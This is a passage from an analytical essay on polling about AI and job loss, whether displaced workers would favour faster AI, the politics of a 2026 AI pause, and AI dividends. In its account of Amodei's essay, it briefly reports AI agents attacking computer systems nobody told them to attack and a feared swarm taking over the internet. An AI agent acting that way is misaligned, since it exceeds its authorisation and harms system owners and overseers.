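That reasoning doesn't work for displaced workers, because AP-NORC's sample probably included only about 40 of them. Three would want faster development if they shared the general view, and six or seven would if they were twice as likely to want it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

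The wording of these questions also makes the answers ambiguous. A person who answers "too fast" may want a few months' delay or a permanent ban. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults by telephone on March 19–23 whether AI was moving faster than they had expected. 51% said it was, but someone delighted by the progress could give the same answer as someone frightened by it.

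### Whose jobs people worry about

Between about a quarter and more than three-quarters of Americans are worried about AI and jobs, depending mostly on whose jobs the pollster mentions. Quinnipiac University asked employed people about their own jobs and everyone about jobs in general. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports workers' fears about any technology, not only AI. YouGov and Reuters asked about families or households. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) each include a question about the whole country. The Pew document gives the exact wording behind McClain and Park's figures.

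| What people worried about or expected | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology making their own job obsolete | Saad, workers, published in September | 27% |
| AI making their own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University, 800 employed adults, March | 30% |
| AI replacing jobs they and their families depend on | YouGov, May | 51% |
| AI putting them or someone in their household out of work | Reuters, 4,531 adults, June | 53% |
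| AI reducing job opportunities for people | Quinnipiac University, 1,397 adults, March | 70% |
| AI leading to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center, 3,488 adults, June | 71% |
| AI reducing the number of US jobs over 10 years | Gallup, 2026 | 79% |

These answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while nine workers in ten correctly felt safe. Some people may also find it easier to picture a stranger losing a job than losing their own.

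The gambling theory is about people whose own work and income are insecure. Someone who expects a worse labor market but feels safe has little reason to take chances. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed Americans concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026.

### Income

Poorer Americans worry somewhat more about losing work to AI. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about the jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Quinnipiac University divided respondents into four household income groups. In the table, the figures on obsolete jobs and on using AI at work cover only employed people.

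| Household income | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 30% | 32% | 31% | 21% |
| Very concerned about this | 14% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Use AI in their job | 11% | 27% | 41% | 62% |
| Excited about AI | 29% | 35% | 36% | 52% |
| Think AI will do more good than harm in their daily life | 26% | 38% | 37% | 52% |
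| Think the government does too little to regulate AI | 74% | 74% | 77% | 75% |

Enthusiasm for AI rises with income, the opposite of what we would expect if having less to lose made people keen on it. The richest group was twice as likely as the poorest to expect AI to do more good than harm and nearly six times as likely to use it at work, so its enthusiasm may come partly from finding AI useful. However, people at every income level were about equally likely to want more regulation.

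These figures are only weak evidence against the gambling theory because they record people's current earnings, not their past earnings. A cashier who has always earned $35,000 is poor but has suffered no loss, while a laid-off manager whose household income has fallen from $180,000 to $90,000 has suffered a large loss and falls in the table's second group.

An Ipsos survey of 1,533 people in the American workforce on June 11–16 comes a little closer to measuring economic loss because it included people without jobs. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 41% of unemployed workers thought AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed workers. The shares who called the effect very negative were 17% and 8%, respectively. Groundwork Collaborative, which commissioned the survey, is an advocacy group with an interest in who loses from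 AI.

If the unemployed made up about 4% of the sample, as they do of the workforce, Ipsos reached only 60 or 70 of them, and the 14-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce. Few of them can have lost their jobs to AI, and someone out of work may blame AI for a slow job search that has other causes. Still, the poll shows no sign that losing work makes people see AI as a way to recover.

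### Occupation

In a Quinnipiac University poll, about 32% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. Sixty percent of blue-collar workers weren't concerned at all. The two groups were almost equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities overall (71% and 73%).

Yet blue-collar workers liked AI less. Among them, 59% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 50% of white-collar workers. Nearly half of white-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers, so white-collar workers feared more for their own work but were also getting more out of the technology. If the 800 employed respondents were split about evenly between the two groups, gaps of nine or ten points are only slightly larger than the margin of error.

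Two categories are also very broad, and each mixes people whom AI is replacing with people it is helping. YouGov's write-up of its May poll gives no results by occupation, and AP-NORC's summary breaks down opinions about AI's pace only by party. Pollsters have good data on whether Americans think AI is moving too fast, and some on how different kinds of workers feel about AI, but these polls don't show how views on its pace differ by type of work.

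People's written answers make it clearer why manual workers feel safer. In April, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked 2,702 registered voters how people should earn a living if AI keeps doing more of the work. Nearly 1,000 wrote an answer. They most often suggested jobs that involve human contact, such as nursing and teaching, and many recommended skilled trades. "Learn a trade. AI will never turn a wrench," wrote one Republican woman. An electrician thought his job was safe for 10 to 20 years, but not forever.

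Most of these voters recommended safer work, much as the Swiss did when they chose careers for an imagined child. Some wanted a universal basic income instead. Both are ways to reduce risk, though people may be more cautious when advising others than when choosing for themselves.

Graduates have also become more worried that technology will make their jobs obsolete. They used to be much less concerned than workers without degrees, but Gallup found that by August 2023 the two groups were about equally concerned.

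Mathematicians are a recent and extreme case. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

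Most of these people still had their positions, so their work was precarious but they had not been displaced. But they had spent years preparing for a career that now looked less likely, and if that career is their reference point, they already had a loss to recover. They would be worth asking about the pace of AI, because the change came quickly and they understand the technology better than most. Knowing that they are less likely to stay in the field isn't enough to tell whether they would rather slow AI down, move into a safer job or join a start-up that builds it.

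### A large study of regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a much bigger survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Income predicted people's answers but occupational class did not, though this may not settle which matters more.

Respondents, however, rated how much they agreed "that AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, so their answers don't measure worry about jobs or a wish for slower development. The average was 5.28. After Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for age, education, attitudes and country, scores were higher than those of people on low incomes by 0.39 points among people on middle incomes and 0.62 points among people on high incomes. Professionals, skilled office workers and manual workers all scored within 0.09 points of people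 outside the labor force, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Lundgren and Tallberg's result only weakly supports their suggestion that concern about losing jobs to AI may be widely shared instead of concentrated in particular occupations. People want AI regulated for many reasons, including privacy and policing. The analysis also compared workers with the same income and education, which removes much of the difference between a lawyer and a warehouse worker. The occupational classes don't measure exposure to AI or identify anyone who lost a job.

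In a second part of the study, which is more relevant to gambling, each person read nine pairs of proposed AI regulations and chose one from each pair. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety.

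The preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points weaker among well-paid, highly educated professionals than among people who were none of those things. The better-off were more supportive of regulating AI, but also more willing to let the regulation favor innovation. If innovation is the bolder choice, the people with the most to lose were the boldest in this study, although they could also expect to gain more from innovation.

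Safety appealed more to people who expected AI to harm them at work than to people who expected it to help them. The gambling theory would predict the opposite if threatened workers saw innovation as a chance to recover. But the respondents weren't given odds or payoffs, and people who expect harm from AI may doubt that innovation would help.

### Why worried people are more pessimistic

People who worry more about jobs are also more pessimistic about AI. In the YouGov poll, 74% of people who were very worried about the jobs they rely on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who weren't worried at all.

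Fear of losing work could make people pessimistic about AI, but it is equally possible that people who already think AI will be bad for society expect it to be bad for their jobs too. Distrust of technology companies or a habit of reading alarming news could also produce both attitudes. And the two questions overlap, because job losses are one of AI's long-term effects on society, so a person who expects mass unemployment would naturally answer both pessimistically.

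Even if worry did cause pessimism, this wouldn't show whether worried people are less willing to gamble, because someone can expect a bad outcome and still take the chance if her other options are worse. Testing this would require comparing worried workers' views on the pace of AI development with those of unworried people, but YouGov's article compares only their optimism and pessimism.

The correlation is evidence against one simple version of the theory, in which people who feel threatened start to see AI as a hopeful long shot. Some may, but 74% of the very worried were pessimistic, and some of the other 26% must have been neutral or unsure.

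### Who expects to share in the gains

Many Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth without adding jobs, according to *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). In October, Axios and the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults for an index of attitudes to AI, which came out at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100.

In a YouGov poll, 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 8% thought it very likely. In Groundwork Collaborative's survey, 51% of workers thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Another 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit.

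People were more optimistic about their own jobs, but their expectations varied with education and pay. About 46% of college graduates and 40% of people earning more than $100,000 thought AI would help them with their work and improve their jobs, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. One in ten workers earning under $50,000 thought AI would replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners. Among Black workers, 12% expected this, compared with 4% of white workers.

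People who expect the gains from AI to be shared are much more hopeful about it. In the YouGov poll, 55% of those who thought it likely that everyone would benefit were optimistic, while 69% of those who thought it unlikely were pessimistic. As with job worry, it is unclear whether the expectation causes the optimism or the reverse. But the pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which the risk a person will accept depends more on the gain she expects than on how poor she is.

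Quinnipiac University found that only 24% of Americans would support an AI data center in their community. When interviewers read these supporters three possible reasons, 77% chose job creation, more than chose tax revenue or the prospect of a technology hub. Here too, most supporters wanted a particular benefit, though the poll doesn't show whether they had recently lost work.

Pollsters could test this more directly by asking people what risk of catastrophe they would accept for a stated rise in their own income. The questions described here are about speed, jobs, concern and harm, and none of them gives a probability of disaster. If a pollster left out the size of the gain, a poor person who accepted only a 1% risk might look cautious when she simply expected to gain little.

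### Adults under 30

Young Americans worry more than others about losing work to AI, but they are less likely to think it is developing too fast. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about jobs they and their families rely on. In the same age group, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. A third of adults under 30 were optimistic about its long-term effects, compared with 19% of people aged 45 to 64.

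Young adults feel insecure, and 45% of them think it at least somewhat likely that everyone will benefit economically from AI, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. This looks like the best evidence for the gambling theory in any of these polls.

Young adults were more content with the current pace of AI, but hardly any wanted it to speed up. Nearly all of those who didn't think AI was moving too fast thought its pace was about right, leaving only about 3% who thought it was too slow.

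Young people may also be less worried about their own jobs than their answers suggest. Quinnipiac University found that only 26% of employed members of Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete, compared with 34% of employed millennials, the next older generation. YouGov's question included jobs that families depend on, so some young respondents may have been thinking of their parents. Quinnipiac put its question to employed people, so its results leave out young people who have no job yet and worry about getting one. Reuters found that fear of job loss in the household was spread fairly evenly across ages.

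The change over time is harder to fit with gambling. McClain and Park report these figures for adults under 30:

| Adults under 30 who | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 61% | 73% |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 39% | 55% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 19% | 11% |

Enthusiasm fell as expectations of job loss rose. Gallup found a similar shift. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Only 5% now expect AI to create more jobs, down from 14% in 2025. If fear of losing work made young people more willing to gamble on AI, their enthusiasm should have grown over these years. Other things changed too, including how much people knew about AI, so the trend doesn't prove that job fears turned them against it.

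In YouGov's poll, the oldest group was the most likely to say AI is moving too fast, although Bostrom argued that the old have more reason than the young to want an early launch of superintelligence. Many in that group probably don't expect AI to extend their lives.

### Poorer countries

People in poorer countries tend to be less gloomy about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 37 countries, in which concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the main figures. In the median country, 46% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, 9% expected more jobs and 25% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was 76% in South Korea and Australia and 71% in the United States. Nigerians were almost evenly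 divided between expecting more jobs and expecting fewer.

GZERO Media (2026) reports a similar pattern from an international study of people's views on whether AI will make society better or worse. Nigerians were the most positive on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

Some of this apparent hope is uncertainty. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were "not sure" how AI would affect jobs than expected losses. TechSpot reports that within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to predict job losses, largely because poorer people were more often unsure. Lundgren and Tallberg found the weakest support for regulating AI in India, but 58% of their Indian sample was highly educated before they adjusted it, so they had few answers from the country's poorest people.

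The wording of the question matters here as well. Brazil was among the most positive countries in the study that GZERO Media described, but in a 25-country survey that Pew Research Center published in 2025, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Someone could easily expect AI to improve society and still feel uneasy about it. Predicting job losses doesn't always go with feeling worried, either. Only 16% of South Koreans in the Pew survey were mainly concerned, although a year later South Koreans were among the likeliest in the world to expect fewer jobs.

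None of this shows that poverty makes people gamble on AI. A Nigerian graduate entering a growing technology industry may be poor by American standards but better off than her parents, so she isn't trying to win back a loss. GZERO Media links the optimism in developing countries to hopes for economic growth and wider opportunity. That is closer to the reasoning of rich Americans who find AI useful at work than to the position of a laid-off writer in New Jersey. Fewer jobs in poorer countries may also be exposed to AI so far, which would give people there less to fear from it.

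## What this means for the politics of an AI pause

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four of the biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. It began with a morning essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right," and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed later that day.

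In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should keep training models rather than halt, but take enough time to make them safe and have outside evaluators check their work. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He listed economic disruption among AI's risks, but neither of his reasons for slowing down was about jobs.

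On November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei rejects the word "pause," but a deliberate slowdown is an AI pause in the broad sense.

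Berkowitz notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and outlaw the most advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The head of the chipmaker Nvidia also argued against slowing down, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can."

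President Trump's main objection is China. The day after Amodei's first essay, he said the government could set guardrails but that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened the warnings to "hoaxes" such as global warming (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also cited China when he opposed a moratorium (Saunders, *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*, 2026). Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

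On September 29, Trump met the AI industry's leaders at the White House. Basu (2026) sums up his terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Binding rules have had less support. On December 1, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic."

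Street protests have been small. In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Many more people have opposed data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and in November they could do so by voting.

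### What the November midterms showed

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also campaigned against data centers, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities.

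It is less clear that AI decided many votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also bases the claim in its title on exit polls.

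Both findings can be right. A voter may choose a candidate because of prices and still count AI among several major factors. NBC's question also combined AI with data centers. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues. The poll's sponsor, an organization founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had campaigned against, had no reason to play the issue down.

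In races where AI-focused groups spent money, the candidate's party probably mattered much more to the result than AI did. Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic, supported candidates of both parties. Gage names four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. Two groups hostile to the industry opposed ten candidates, all of whom lost, but nearly all were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

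The results also don't show that people voted out of fear for their jobs. Superville and Tang report complaints about farmland, water and electricity bills. In the discussion Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said voters felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. None of these results separates people who had lost work from those who hadn't.

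Votes cast for local reasons could still slow AI down. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity. He also expects the new Congress to pass a strong law on the most powerful models early in 2027, though the law would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

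### Threatened workers as a base for a pause

If threatened people want protection, job losses should build support for a pause. Much of the evidence on threatened workers fits this. The most worried Spanish workers were the most supportive of slowing technology, and German workers grew more cautious before their workplaces closed. Labow found that about eight in ten Americans think protecting workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI, with little difference between the parties.

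But people can want protection without wanting a pause. A retraining course or a union contract helps a worker without delaying any AI model. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein and colleagues, which found that automation and AI don't raise support for candidates who promise to protect workers in the way that offshoring does. Offshoring may be easier to campaign against because tariffs are a familiar remedy and foreigners are easy to blame.

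The movement could also weaken over time. The German workers' caution had disappeared one to two years after the closure. If AI affects people in the same way, a campaign for a pause would appeal more to workers who expect to lose their jobs than to those who already have, and it would lose supporters as they settled into new work. It could last only if AI kept threatening new groups, which might well happen if progress is fast.

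Worry also doesn't always lead to action. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in an interview published by Fortune that his main concern was AI taking jobs, including his own. But he expected AI to keep evolving whatever he did. Someone who feels that way may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast but never vote, march or donate over the issue.

### The case that displacement favors speed

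In American polls, economically insecure people are mostly less enthusiastic about AI than others. This counts against the opposite prediction, that displaced people will resent any delay because they have little to lose and want what AI could give them. Bostrom's argument that the poor and the sick should prefer an earlier launch supports that prediction. So does the fact that some people turned to lottery tickets or cryptocurrency after losing work, although those were private bets.

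Even a strong effect would change few minds overall. Suppose AI displaced 9% of American workers, the upper end of Goldman Sachs's estimate, and a third of them switched from thinking AI was moving too fast to thinking it was moving too slowly. That would be 3% of workers, or about 2% of adults, so the share of adults who think AI is moving too fast would fall from 64% to 62%. A third is probably too high, since even among the least secure people in the French and British survey, far fewer had a taste for bad bets.

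In May, young adults were more comfortable with the pace of AI, which was the best sign in the polls of a willingness to gamble on it. That may not have lasted, because by September people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 and over, according to Fortune's report on the AP-NORC poll.

### Votes for unpredictable politicians

Displaced voters could also change AI policy without thinking about AI. If they back a candidate because he promises to overturn the economic order, they get his AI policy as well. In 2016, Trump won more support in American areas where industrial robots had spread further. Some of the voters there who helped elect him probably wanted protection from economic change. Ten years later, he is the most powerful opponent of slowing AI, a new source of that change.

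Sanders, another populist, also wants to overturn much of the existing economic order, but he would ban the technology Trump wants to win with. Gage finds that left-wing and Trump-supporting populists both oppose data centers. Trump's position is hard to predict. In just over two weeks in September he accepted the idea of guardrails, ruled out brakes and signed a safety accord. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat could lead Trump to sign a law he would have rejected a year ago.

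The Brexit and German studies suggest that economic loss has only a small effect on such votes. But when few people base their vote on AI, a small shift in who wins office can matter more to AI policy than a large shift in opinion about AI. The election studies don't indicate whether the result would be faster or slower AI development, so displacement may make AI policy more erratic without pushing it in either direction.

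### What could turn caution into a gamble

Threatened workers might be more willing to gamble on AI if they believed they would share in the gains, and politicians and AI executives have proposed several ways to share them. In May 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue, which the government would redistribute. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee, called for a tax on robots and for large companies to give their workers stock. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI.

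A 3% tax would raise too little to make people much more willing to gamble on AI. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year from Americans, the tax would bring in $30 billion, or about $110 for each of roughly 270 million adults. On Jones's curve with γ at 2, a displaced worker with an income of $28,000 would accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for $110 a year. She would accept a 2.3% risk for a 10% rise in income, but paying every adult $2,800 would cost about $760 billion a year.

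A worker also has to believe that the dividend will be paid. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A worker who could lose her job next year has good reason to doubt a dividend that depends on a law that hasn't passed. Payments that started before the layoffs would be more convincing.

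There is little polling on these ideas. Change Research and Golin and Rauh found support for a basic income. The main other evidence comes from Battiston and colleagues, who asked people to choose a policy from a list of nine. Reading any of the three statements about AI, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, a category that included a universal income. None of these researchers asked people whether a payment would change their view of how fast AI should develop.

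According to the desperation threshold model, losses deep enough to leave basic needs unmet could also make people more willing to take risks. But a tenant who will be evicted on Friday needs money by Friday. A lottery ticket might provide it, whereas faster AI development couldn't for years. Desperation should therefore appear first in private gambling or in votes for a candidate who promises cash, and only later, if ever, in support for faster AI development.

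People who believe that only AI can reverse their losses would have a stronger reason to support fast AI development. This is clearest for people who are ill. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A laid-off worker can retrain or move, but a patient with no treatment may have nothing else to hope for. Displaced workers might accept much more risk if they also came to see AI as their only hope, for instance because every occupation they could retrain for was shrinking too.

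Trump's argument about China could have a similar effect by making delay look like a certain loss, since people in experiments often gamble when they face one. His argument has had limited success so far. Just under half of Americans rate competing with China on AI as highly important, according to Fortune, and Labow found that 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly.

### Two effects of compensation

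Compensation can stop desperate people from gambling, but it can also make rapid AI more acceptable. Its effect depends largely on whether people receive the money regardless of what happens to AI. Unemployment insurance is paid regardless, like the lump sum that removed most of the extra gambling in Hirshman and colleagues' experiment, but a dividend from AI profits is paid only if AI succeeds.

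The table applies Jones's curve, with γ = 2, to a displaced worker who now earns $28,000. Each figure is the highest risk of catastrophe she would accept in exchange for fast AI.

| What she expects fast AI to do to her wages | No payment | $8,000 a year whatever happens to AI | $8,000 a year only if fast AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut them by $4,000 | Rejects even safe AI | Rejects even safe AI | 3.1% |
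| Leave them unchanged | 0% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Double them | 11.4% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

Guaranteed money makes the hopeful worker more careful because she has more to lose, and it doesn't persuade the fearful one. The dividend makes all three workers more willing to accept risk. A government that wanted to discourage desperate bets would therefore choose guaranteed money, while a company that wanted public support for speed would promise a dividend. An $8,000 dividend for every adult would cost about $2.2 trillion a year, so the promise would be hard to believe.

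Real workers may be harder to win over than the hypothetical worker in the table, since the worried Spanish workers didn't want more generous benefits. Financial incentives did improve opinions of automation in the nine-country survey, but nobody has tested whether people who have actually lost work would respond to an AI dividend.

### Jobs and catastrophe as grounds for a pause

Theusch fears both driverless trucks and killer robots, which call for different laws. Amodei's proposed waiting period before AI helps to build its successor wouldn't protect truck drivers' jobs, and a ban on training more powerful models might do little to stop trucking companies from using automation that already works. To protect Theusch's job, the government would have to limit where companies can use AI or tax them for replacing drivers. Those rules would do little about the danger that worries Amodei, which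 can arise inside a laboratory before any employer has bought the model.

The two groups would also disagree about when a pause should end, so successful safety research would divide people who had campaigned together. Someone who fears catastrophe could support restarting once researchers had shown that the systems were safe. People worried about unemployment would see that as the worst time to restart, because employers can use safe, reliable systems for more jobs.

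People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who fear losing their jobs to AI also need different things from other countries. A catastrophe that began in China could kill Americans, so people who fear one need some agreement with Beijing, however difficult. A country could protect truck drivers with domestic rules alone, because a delivery from Des Moines to Minneapolis can't be done from abroad. Protecting programmers would be harder, because foreign competitors could use AI and sell their software for less.

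Bans on new data centers seem to serve both groups, since they limit the computing power available for AI. But a company short of computing power could prioritize training its next model and sell less AI to employers. That would spare some jobs but leave much of the danger of catastrophe in place. People who fear catastrophe would want limits on training runs specifically, while people who fear for their jobs might not care how large a training run was.

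A broad demand to slow everything down can hide these differences. Labow's poll suggests many people would support one, since about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize both human control and workers. An AI dividend could divide those supporters. The worker in the table who expects no change in her wages would accept up to a 5.4% risk of catastrophe for $8,000 a year, so a believable offer could persuade her to stop supporting a pause if she thought the risk was 1%. If she thought it was 10%, she would still want a pause, even if the law guaranteed the money.
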